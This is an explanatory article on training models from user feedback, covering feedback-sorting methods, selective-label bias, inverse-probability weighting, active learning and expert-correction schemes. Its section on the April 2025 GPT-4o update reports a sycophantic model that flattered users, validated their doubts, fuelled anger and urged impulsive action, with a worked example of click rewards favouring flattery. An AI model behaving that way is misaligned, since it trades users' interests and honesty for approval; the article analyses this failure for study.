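Kongsilp's reader accepts or rejects a reaction as a whole, but one message may contain a correction, a personal preference and an unrelated request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* introduces SLIFT, a method that splits each message into single points. For each point, the model checks whether every fully valid answer to the original task must satisfy it.

- If so, the point is a Fix, such as a factual correction, and should change the model's default behaviour.
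- If the point fits the task but a valid answer could do without it, it is a Spec. A request to explain something with a kitchen analogy is one example. The model should apply it only in suitable cases.
- If the point gives no reliable target, it is Null and teaches nothing. This covers vague remarks, conflicting demands and separate requests, such as one for a poem.

Qwen3-8B sorted messages from real users and labeled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. A separate model agreed with 83–85% of a sample of these labels.

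SLIFT trains two adapters. The first learns to answer as the original model would if it had the Fix points in its prompt. A second term in its loss keeps it close to the original model's behaviour without feedback, so that a factual correction doesn't also change the style. The second adapter learns from the Spec points. It receives the task and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or describes a change, which the first adapter makes. In tests, it changed fewer than 20% of answers.

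SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, from 82.6% to 86.4%. Almost all of that gain depended on keeping Fix and Spec points separate. When the first adapter learned both, the score was only 82.9%. The second adapter also needed examples in which the right decision was to change nothing. Without them, the score fell to 72.2%, well below that of the untrained model.

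When a user's reaction doesn't include a request for change, SLIFT labels it Null, so it learns nothing from a polite "thank you" after a failure or from deserved praise. And if a user can't see that a booking failed, SLIFT has no complaint to learn from.

The same study gives a reason for caution about simulated users. A judge model rated the first feedback on each task as fully usable if it was relevant and specific and showed both what was wrong and what to change. Simulated users met that standard in 97.0% of tasks, and real users in 50.4%.

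### Learning from the next message without sorting it

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message whole. In their method, self-distillation, the training signal for each word of the model's reply is

A = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

If a complaint lowers a word's probability from 40% to 10%, A is ln(0.25) = −1.39, and the update makes the model less likely to use that word. If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the two probabilities are almost the same, so A is close to zero and the message has little effect, even without a filter.

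A change of subject sometimes produced a weak positive signal, though, particularly for words the model had been uncertain about. A user who gives up and asks about something else could therefore slightly reinforce a bad answer. Kongsilp's third reader would treat the user's silence about the answer as no verdict.

Evidence conflicts on whether self-distillation improves a model. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training on real conversations. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers Qwen3-8B's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for answer length.

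| Method and data | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, conversations chosen for their feedback | 83.9 → 85.0 | 49.3 → 51.9 | Kleine Buening and colleagues |
| Self-distillation, random conversations | 83.9 → 84.5 | 49.3 → 50.7 | Kleine Buening and colleagues |
| Self-distillation, another selection | 82.6 → 79.8 | 44.5 → 41.8 | *Different Feedback, Different Updates* |
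| SLIFT, same selection | 82.6 → 86.4 | 44.5 → 47.7 | *Different Feedback, Different Updates* |

All the conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. But the two groups selected and processed them differently, and the negative result comes from the developers of a competing method. The first two rows are a fairer test of selection, because only the data changed. Choosing conversations that contained feedback produced roughly twice the gains that random selection did. It also avoided the small drop, from 14.0% to 13.4%, that random conversations caused on difficult maths and coding prompts.

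Neither result shows whose wishes the model should learn. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that self-distillation doesn't distinguish well-meant from malicious feedback. It also trains the model to follow sincere users who want the wrong thing, a problem that a company with hundreds of millions of users had already encountered in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

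The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its detailed account, OpenAI wrote that the changes together had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both accounts describe what the company believed soon after the event, and neither gives the weights of the rewards or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

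A simple example shows how such a reward can change a model's behaviour even if every click is sincere. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.70 on the main reward and earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and earns a thumbs-up 75% of the time. If the clicks have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

honest: 0.70(1 − w) + 0.60w = 0.70 − 0.10w

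flattering: 0.60(1 − w) + 0.75w = 0.60 + 0.15w

The honest reply wins as long as w is below 0.4. Above that, training favours flattery, although users' tastes haven't changed.

Users don't always prefer agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

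But in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, the difference rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study people's values in five countries, the difference was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. The bias therefore depends on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to judge. Clicks in ChatGPT are probably more like the votes in Chatbot Arena.

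OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. Their approval was weak evidence, since the same taste for agreeable replies could have distorted both the training and the trial.

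The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the new version. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction.

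An uncertainty filter would probably not have prevented any of this. A thumbs-up is a clear reaction, so a rule that excludes unclear reactions would have kept it. Filtering by the model's confidence in its answer is not a reliable way to catch flattery either, since a model can flatter someone with high confidence. A filter that dropped every episode flagged by a user would have made the problem worse, because it would have removed the thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI says usually mean that something went wrong, and kept the praise.

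The fault lay in the average of many reactions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether users' claims are valid and rebalancing the data where agreement would be wrong. That might have reduced the bias, because it targets a particular error and doesn't depend on uncertainty. OpenAI's only warning came from its testers and concerned the model as a whole, so the company would have had to hold back the entire update to act on it.

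## The bias left when uncertain episodes are dropped

A filter that removes mostly bad targets can still distort what a model learns, because the remaining episodes are not a fair sample of its work. Suppose 50 of a coding model's 1,000 daily episodes involve a newly released programming library. The model is unsure of 200 episodes, including 40 of those 50. If the filter drops all 200, the library's share of the training data falls from 5% to 1.25%. The next version learns little about the library, so it is still unsure of most requests that involve it, and the filter drops those too.

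The developer may not notice, because the filter also distorts measured accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, the model was right in 760 of 800 confident episodes and 120 of 200 unsure ones. A developer who measures accuracy only on the episodes that passed the filter gets 760/800 = 95%, but the true figure is 880/1,000 = 88%. If accuracy on the unsure episodes later fell from 60% to 30%, true accuracy would drop to 82% while the measured figure stayed at 95%.

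### Outcomes that nobody sees

This bias is a case of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes a learner can observe. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Machine-learning researchers formalised the problem in 2017. Medical statisticians had long known it as verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test.

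How far a developer can correct the bias depends on why the outcomes are missing. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, set out the standard distinction. Let X be everything the developer has recorded about an episode, y its outcome, and a = 1 if the developer observes that outcome. The outcomes are missing at random if

P(a = 1 | X, y) = P(a = 1 | X)

In other words, among episodes with the same record, the chance of seeing the outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome was. If it does, the data are missing not at random.

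A filter that drops episodes based only on a logged confidence score meets the condition. A reviewer's flag may not, because the reviewer may be responding to something that isn't in the log, such as a phone call from an angry customer. The developer then can't fully correct the bias from the log, because nobody can adjust for a factor they can't observe, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains.

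### Keeping a few unsure episodes

When the filter's rule is known, a developer can correct the bias by keeping each uncertain episode with a known probability q, rather than dropping them all, and weighting each kept episode by 1/q. Survey statisticians have used this method, called inverse-probability weighting, since Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described it in 1952.

With q = 0.1, about 20 of the 200 unsure episodes remain, each with a weight of 10. On average the model was right in 12 of them, so the estimated accuracy is

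(760 + 12 × 10) / 1,000 = 88%

The estimate is correct on average, but it can be too high or too low on any given day. If the kept episodes happen to include only nine right answers, the estimate is 85%, and if they include 15, it is 91%. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the truth, is √(120(1 − q)/q) / 1,000, which grows quickly as q shrinks.

| q | Unsure episodes kept | Weight of each | Standard deviation of the estimate |
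|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 10.9 points |

Averaging over 30 days at q = 0.1 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.6 points, provided that the model's accuracy stayed the same.

Training on the weighted episodes is noisier for the same reason. A common approximation for the effective number of episodes is (Σw)²/Σw². Here that is 1,000²/(800 + 20 × 100) = 357, so training on the 820 remaining episodes is about as noisy as training on 357 equally weighted ones.

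The weights also multiply mistakes. If the model supplied its own targets, about eight of the 20 sampled episodes have wrong targets, and these count as 80. Adding the 40 wrong targets in the confident group brings the share of wrong targets back to 12%, the same as with no filter. The repair therefore makes sense for training only if the sampled episodes have reliable targets from outside the model. But reviewers need to check only 20 unsure episodes a day instead of 200.

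The repair fails completely when q is zero, because weighting can't replace episodes that are missing entirely. A fixed confidence threshold sets q to zero for every episode below it. In the example, the developer would know only that true accuracy lies between 76%, if the model got all 200 unsure episodes wrong, and 96%, if it got them all right. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the more general point that selective labels alone don't determine a model's average loss, so any estimate needs further assumptions.

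One such assumption is that patterns in the kept episodes also hold in the dropped ones. This is hard to defend when the filter dropped those episodes for being different. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can check the accuracy of a model's confidence on cases without outcomes, so that confidence can't show whether the assumption holds.

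### How much to explore

Learning theorists call a similar problem apple tasting. A learner sees apples one at a time and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. Users often don't check the messages it marks as spam, so it gets feedback only on the messages it lets through.

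A learner that always acts on its current belief can fail to correct a mistake. If it wrongly believes that green apples are rotten, it discards every green apple and never finds out. To correct the belief, it has to taste some of the apples it would otherwise discard.

Suppose the learner tastes each of these apples with probability ε. Over T apples, this costs at most about εT extra mistakes. Suppose also that the learner must discover M wrongly rejected apples before its beliefs are right. Each discovery takes 1/ε such apples on average, which adds about M/ε mistakes. The total

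εT + M/ε

is smallest at ε = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(MT). That agrees with a bound that David Helmbold and colleagues proved in 2000, which also counts the rotten apples that the learner tastes because it believes they are good.

With 10,000 apples and M = 4, the best exploration rate is 2%, and exploration leads to about 400 mistakes, or 4% of all decisions. With a million apples, the best rate falls to 0.2%, though it never reaches zero, and the mistakes fall to 0.4% of decisions. If new kinds of apple keep arriving, M grows along with T and the best rate stops falling. A coding model whose users keep adopting new libraries is closer to this case.

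Raman and colleagues prove that, when one of the rules the learner considers is perfect, the unavoidable number of mistakes over T cases stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T, depending on the set of rules. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order of the cases, as a company does when it decides whom to interview first. This adds a fourth possibility, in which mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of T. But if the labels are noisy, as users' reactions are, the excess mistakes still grow roughly with √T at best.

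A developer with an update filter usually has an easier problem than the apple taster. The model has already answered the user, so keeping the episode exposes nobody to another bad answer. The developer can also use a sampled episode only to measure accuracy, without training on it. The developer faces the full apple-tasting problem when the system also withholds uncertain answers, as Cursor's Tab does with unpromising suggestions.

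### Bias in lending and medical records

Lenders rarely learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but Monedo, an online lender, once approved a random sample of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues used its records of small loans in Spain. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the usual way, and on 66% of 1,967 loans approved at random.

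In return, Monedo could find out how well its scoring model worked. Tests on ordinary approvals overstated its performance, with a typical error of 0.12 in AUROC. Reweighting the accepted borrowers to resemble all applicants did not reduce this error, because some kinds of applicant were never accepted, which is the q = 0 problem in real data. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 by using an existing scoring model to estimate how likely each rejected applicant was to default, then averaging over many random draws of the missing outcomes.

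Correcting the training data helped much less. A model trained only on accepted borrowers had an AUROC of 0.798 on the random sample, compared with 0.804 after reweighting and 0.817 with the best method. That method also uses a filter, which sets aside the rejected applicants most and least like the accepted ones, then guesses outcomes for the rest only where a simple model is confident. Setting those applicants aside contributed most of the gain, so a filter can be useful when the targets are guesses. Labelling every rejected applicant as a bad risk gave the lowest AUROC, 0.668. A developer who counted every unsure episode as a failure would be making a similar assumption.

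The effect was worse in medical records, where models' rankings of patients reversed outside the tested group. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm a blocked coronary artery only with an invasive test, so the models learned from tested patients to predict who would later receive a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, the AUROC was 0.740–0.770. Among untested patients, the same models predicted serious heart problems and deaths within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.381–0.478, worse than chance (0.5).

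The reversal can arise because doctors use information that the model doesn't have. For example, 20 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs might have a heart problem that an ECG can't show. If doctors test 18 of those 20, because of chest pain or a blood test, and only 49 of the other 980, then 18 of the 67 tested patients (27%) have the problem, compared with 2 of the 933 untested patients (0.2%). A model trained only on the tested group may learn that a normal ECG is a sign of danger.

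The two AUROC ranges refer to different outcomes, so the change of outcome may explain part of the drop. But an unrelated outcome would give an AUROC near 0.5, not well below it. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that do show on an ECG still ranked patients usefully, with AUROCs of 0.680–0.709.

Human flags could mislead a chatbot in the same way. If reviewers correct routine-looking requests only after a complaint, most of the corrected ones will have gone wrong, and a model trained on them may learn to distrust routine requests.

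### Loops in policing and intensive care

Selection bias can grow when a system retrains on data that its own decisions selected. The evidence for this comes mostly from mathematical models and simulations. The lending and ECG results come from real records, but they cover only one round of selection.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, and these become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day, the only officer patrols the district whose colour matches a randomly drawn ball. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

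Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting number of balls in their urn model, so the system never learns that the rates are equal.

They also ran the model with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California. In a fair allocation between the two districts with the most recorded incidents, 56.7% of patrols would have gone to the first, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported made the error smaller but didn't remove it.

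Ensign and colleagues' repair discards more of the crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled places. If 90% of patrols go to one of two districts, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. If the districts have equal crime rates, each then adds the same number of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, the patrols then settled near the correct split. Ensign and colleagues describe the repair as a variant of Horvitz and Thompson's method. Like a confidence filter, it drops data, but mostly from the cases the system already observes most often rather than those the model is least certain about.

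In a Los Angeles field trial from November 2011 to January 2013, three police divisions randomly alternated between patrol maps from an algorithm and maps from human analysts. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. The algorithm learned from burglaries and car crimes that the public had reported, not from arrests, which should weaken any feedback loop.

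The trial also did not measure where patrols would concentrate after long use, as Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Brantingham and Mohler contributed to the 2015 report on the trial, and several of the report's authors held a financial stake in the software company PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

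Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Feedback loops appeared both with predictive software and with the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. The software was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias can't be assumed.

A hospital model can spoil its own training data when doctors act on its warnings. If it warns that a patient may die and doctors save the patient, the record pairs dangerous test results with a good outcome. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using intensive-care records divided into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, changed 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted in the next period to survivals, and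 then retrained it.

With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors whom the model correctly cleared fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. For every 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The loss ranged from 9% to 39% of the original share, depending on the conditions, in the version published in a medical journal, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

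Successful warnings account for only part of the loss. Vaid and colleagues also changed the recorded outcome of up to 1% of correct all-clears to death, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because the model rated them low-risk. Survivors far outnumber deaths in intensive care, so even this small percentage could matter a good deal.

Vaid and colleagues also tried dropping every patient whose care had changed because of a prediction. This mostly restored one measure of how well the model ranked patients, but not the share of survivors it correctly predicted would survive. Dropping the episodes that a model has influenced may therefore still leave a developer with a worse model.

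A feedback loop can also make a pessimistic prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model predicts that a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. Such patients die without it, and after retraining the model predicts 0%. The loop would also hide any improvement in the treatment, because these patients never receive it.

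### Who loses most

A confidence filter removes the largest share of data from whichever group the model is least sure about. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily episodes are in English and 100 are in Welsh, and the model is confident in 750 of the English ones and 50 of the Welsh ones. The filter drops 17% of the English episodes and half of the Welsh ones, so the Welsh share of the data falls from 10% to 6.25%.

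Dropping the least confident 20% within each language would keep the Welsh share at 10%, but would also let in 30 Welsh episodes that the model was unsure about. Including them helps if reviewers have corrected them, but if the model supplied the targets, Welsh speakers get more training data with a larger share of it wrong.

People who give less feedback can also lose out. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which a model trained on victims' crime reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people rarely reported crime, whatever the actual crime rate. A chatbot that learns only from users who complain could similarly neglect the needs of users who leave without complaining.

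Treating a missing outcome as a negative one causes a different error. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies "disparate censorship", in which untested people count as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, more of that group's illness goes unrecorded, and the group looks healthier than it is.

Exploration in hiring can help groups that a selective system overlooks. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built a résumé-screening algorithm that raises a candidate's score when its prediction is uncertain, which can help applicants from groups the company has rarely hired. It selected more candidates from under-represented minorities. A confidence filter would instead prevent the system from learning from these uncertain cases.

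### Measuring and limiting the bias

Researchers in several of these fields recommend recording when a model has influenced a case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls for health systems to track everyone affected by a model's predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend running trials that randomly assign hospitals or wards to use a model or go without it, and building models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests the model against experts' best guesses in cases where the outcome can never be known, and against ordinary outcomes in the rest.

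For an update filter, the equivalent is to log each episode's confidence score and its value of q, and to keep q above zero in every group of users. A developer can then use a small checked sample to measure accuracy on all traffic and for each group separately.

Training may need smaller weights than measurement. Kozodoi and colleagues found that reducing the bias a little could improve a model considerably, but correcting it too aggressively made predictions less accurate. In the example of 1,000 episodes, giving the 20 sampled episodes a weight of 3 instead of 10 raises the effective number of episodes from 357 to about 755. But accuracy calculated with the smaller weights would average 92.6%, so the developer still needs the full weight of 10 to estimate the true accuracy of 88%.

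## Asking for the missing corrections

An uncertain episode can become useful for training once someone supplies the right answer. But people can't review everything, so a developer has to decide which episodes to send them. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this choice. Its methods start with many unlabelled examples and try to pick the ones most worth paying someone to label.

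### Labelling what the model is least sure of

Uncertainty sampling, the oldest rule for choosing which examples to label, selects the examples the model is least sure about. David Lewis and William Gale used it in 1994 to train text classifiers with fewer labels. With two possible answers, a common version computes |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of one of them, and picks the examples with the smallest values. An example with p = 0.55 scores 0.10, so it gets a label before one with p = 0.90, which scores 0.80. The proposed safeguard would exclude low-scoring episodes from training, whereas uncertainty sampling sends them for review first.

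Uncertainty sampling usually helps a little when the labels are right. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared it with random choice on three small datasets (breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals). A simple classifier started with 20 labels and requested five more at a time until it had 120. Averaged over that range, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. The benefit shrank as labels became plentiful. On the tumour data, it peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.3 with 400.

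But the cases that confuse a model often confuse people too. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) warns that choosing uncertain cases can therefore increase the share of wrong labels. Uy tested this by making labels wrong more often in the hard cases. For most noise levels in the tumour data, this reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about one point more than the same amount of evenly spread noise. The other two datasets didn't show this effect, and on average uncertainty sampling never did worse than random choice, even with 30% of labels wrong.

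Uncertainty sampling can also run into the noisy TV problem. If a programmer asks for a variable name and two names are equally good, a reviewer's choice between them doesn't make the next such request any less uncertain, so uncertainty sampling selects that request too.

As in the Atari experiments, disagreement among models is a better guide. Suppose 100 models predict which of two replies a person will prefer. If every model gives a probability of 50%, the variance of their predictions is zero and they would learn little from a label. If half give 90% and half give 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would help show which half is wrong.

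Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) used this measure at Google DeepMind to train a nine-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and a rater compared the pair on which 100 small predictors disagreed most. One prompt was to say whether a comment was positive or negative. The predictors disagreed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

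With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model during data collection, since the standard method took all its replies from the original model. The comparisons also came from a simulated rater based on a larger model.

### Buying labels where they change the update

A label is worth more if it changes what the model would otherwise have learned. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, built a method called CARE on this idea. It trains a language model on maths problems by majority vote, but buys the true answer to one problem in five. For a typical batch of 64 problems, it works as follows:

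1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most frequent answer becomes the provisional label.
2. A small classifier estimates the chance that this label is right. It uses the model's internal activations, the length of the solutions and how far their answers agree.
3. The 16 problems with the most reliable labels keep them, at reduced weight. If the classifier gives a label a 90% chance of being right, the update is 0.9 times as strong.
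4. Another classifier estimates, for each remaining problem, how much the true answer would change the update.
5. CARE buys the true answers to the 13 or so problems with the largest expected change.
6. It drops the other 35.
7. The new answers also train both classifiers.

The measure in step four is the corrective advantage gap. A solution's advantage sets how strongly the update makes it more or less probable. It is the solution's reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. The gap is the distance between the eight advantages under the provisional label, Ã, and under the true one, A:

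gap = √Σ(A − Ã)²

In the earlier example of majority voting, five of eight solutions ended in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The vote gives each solution ending in 12 an advantage of 0.77 and every other solution −1.29. If the right answer is 15, the true advantages are 1.73 for each solution ending in 15 and −0.58 for the rest, so the gap between the two sets of advantages is 5.3. If 12 is right, the gap is zero and the label would be wasted.

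If none of the eight solutions is right, they all earn the same true reward, so the true advantages are zero and the gap is 2.8. Getting the answer would then only cancel a bad update, which dropping the problem does without needing the answer. This probably explains part of the trouble with choosing problems by uncertainty. A problem with eight different answers looks as uncertain as possible, but it may have no correct solution to reinforce among the eight.

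The table gives average scores on six maths tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model. Every method between the first and last rows used 20% of the labels.

| Labels bought | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random problems | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Most uncertain problems (highest entropy) | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
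| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing labels by entropy was slightly worse than using no labels on two of the models, and slightly better on the largest. The results varied more on logic puzzles. The four-billion-parameter model scored 26.3 with no labels, 12.8 with labels chosen by entropy, 85.3 with CARE and 90.2 with all labels. For the eight-billion-parameter model, choosing by entropy raised the score from 9.4 to 29.8, but CARE raised it to 91.0.

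These scores reflect both which problems each method chose to label and what it did with the rest. The random, entropy and true-gap methods still trained on the majority answer for the 80% of problems whose labels they didn't request, while CARE dropped most of those problems. When Wang and colleagues left the unlabelled problems out, all the other methods improved. This difference also explains how CARE could beat the true-gap method, which knew the true gaps and only had to pick the largest. So dropping uncertain episodes was a good policy here, provided that the model had no better target for them and the most useful ones had already been sent for labelling.

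A separate, fairer test let each method request labels only for problems where the majority answer was wrong. Choosing by the true gap still gave the largest improvement, and the models trained with the other choices still collapsed. Uncertainty alone was therefore a poor guide to which mistakes mattered.

CARE hasn't been tested on deployed systems, where the true answer may be unknown or disputed. In these experiments, requesting a label meant looking up the correct answer in a dataset. After a warm-up period, CARE requests labels only for problems that its reliability classifier rates as unreliable, so the classifier stops receiving corrections on the problems it rates as reliable. Checking a few problems at random would fill this gap, for the same reason that it fixes the bias of a confidence filter.

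### Robots that ask an expert

An agent that acts over many steps can ask for help before it makes a mistake. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that does this in simulation. Its model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model's weights stay frozen, but at each step it uses four similar examples from a memory of expert demonstrations.

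A small added network predicts how far the robot's planned action is from the one an expert would take. If the predicted distance is above a threshold, the expert acts instead, and the system saves that action for later use.

The system chooses the threshold based on a limit on how often whole tasks may fail. It tries ten thresholds on a set of practice tasks and counts the failures at each. It then calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate equaled the limit. A threshold passes if this probability is at most 0.5%, and the system uses the passing threshold at which it asks for help least often. With a limit of 10%, a threshold with no failures needs at least 51 practice tasks to pass, because the probability with 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.52%.

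With one of the three models tested, the robot completed 62.8% of tasks without help and 72.0% when it asked for help at 49% of steps. When it asked equally often but at random steps, it completed 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time. When it asked whenever the entropy of its actions exceeded a threshold, it completed 70.2% but needed help at 59% of steps.

Each batch of saved corrections makes the old threshold unreliable, because the robot may now find different examples for the same situation, which changes both its action and its uncertainty score. The system has to repeat the calibration on fresh practice tasks after every memory update. As the memory grew, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less.

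Recalibration takes more practice tasks if the guarantee must hold through every update, because Liu and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the updates. With ten rounds and a 10% failure limit, each threshold would need 73 practice tasks without a failure in each round. A developer could manage this in a simulator but not with customers. The "expert" was also another trained model that was always available. A person who had to take over at half of all steps would gain little from delegating the task.

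Robotics researchers have used expert queries for much longer. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced the best-known method, DAgger, in 2011. A robot that only copies an expert's demonstrations never sees how to recover from its own mistakes, because the expert doesn't make them. One error leads it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. In DAgger, the robot acts, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the robot trains on the answers. The total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

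Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to agents that repair software. At each turn, either the student or a stronger model was picked at random to act, with the student picked increasingly often. The stronger model supplied the right action at every turn. Two students trained this way fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than with the best alternative training method. In a variant from *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the expert takes over at a random point and finishes the task, so testing the final result can also check the expert's work.

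Neither method requires the student to be unsure. In both, as in the correction of deployed episodes, the model learns from situations its own actions led to. A confidence filter discards many of those situations.

### A verdict or a correction

A reviewer can often say that an answer is wrong much faster than they can write the right one. Tablan and colleagues compared these two kinds of feedback for agents that write rules to a memory while their weights stay frozen. Each agent attempted 97 banking tasks four times. After each attempt, one version was told only whether it had succeeded, while another also received the correct sequence of actions if it had failed.

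| Feedback to Mistral Large | Success rate | New tasks solved, out of 84 | Solved tasks solved again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 0 | – |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | 5 | 88% |
| Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 22 | 65% |

The 84 tasks in the table are the ones the agent never solved without memory. After a failure, a verdict let the agent record only what to avoid, so the agent still had to find the right action by trial and error. A correction supplied that action. Agents with corrections repeated their successes less consistently, perhaps because they had solved harder tasks. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, also improved with corrections, from 24.8% to 39.7%, but Tablan and colleagues didn't test it with verdicts alone.

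Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate by 10.6 percentage points, about 2.7 times the 3.9-point gain from verdicts. If the gain grew in proportion to the number of episodes reviewed, a reviewer who could give three verdicts in the time of one correction would do about as well with verdicts. Nobody has tested whether the gain grows this way.

The corrections mostly helped with the tasks they came from. On a task it hadn't seen before, an agent with rules from many other tasks in its memory did about as well as an agent with no memory. Corrections are therefore most useful for problems that will recur. The experiment also used perfect feedback, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

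Written corrections can stay useful after the model they were meant for is replaced. When Mistral Large used the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, a larger gain than it got from its own corrections. Delay therefore matters less for corrections than for rewards, because the right answer to a user's request usually stays right.

### Forty reviews for 200 episodes

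In the example of 1,000 daily episodes, the model is uncertain about 200 and gets 80 of them wrong. If a review takes 12 minutes, one person can do 40 in an eight-hour day, and reviewing all 200 would take five people.

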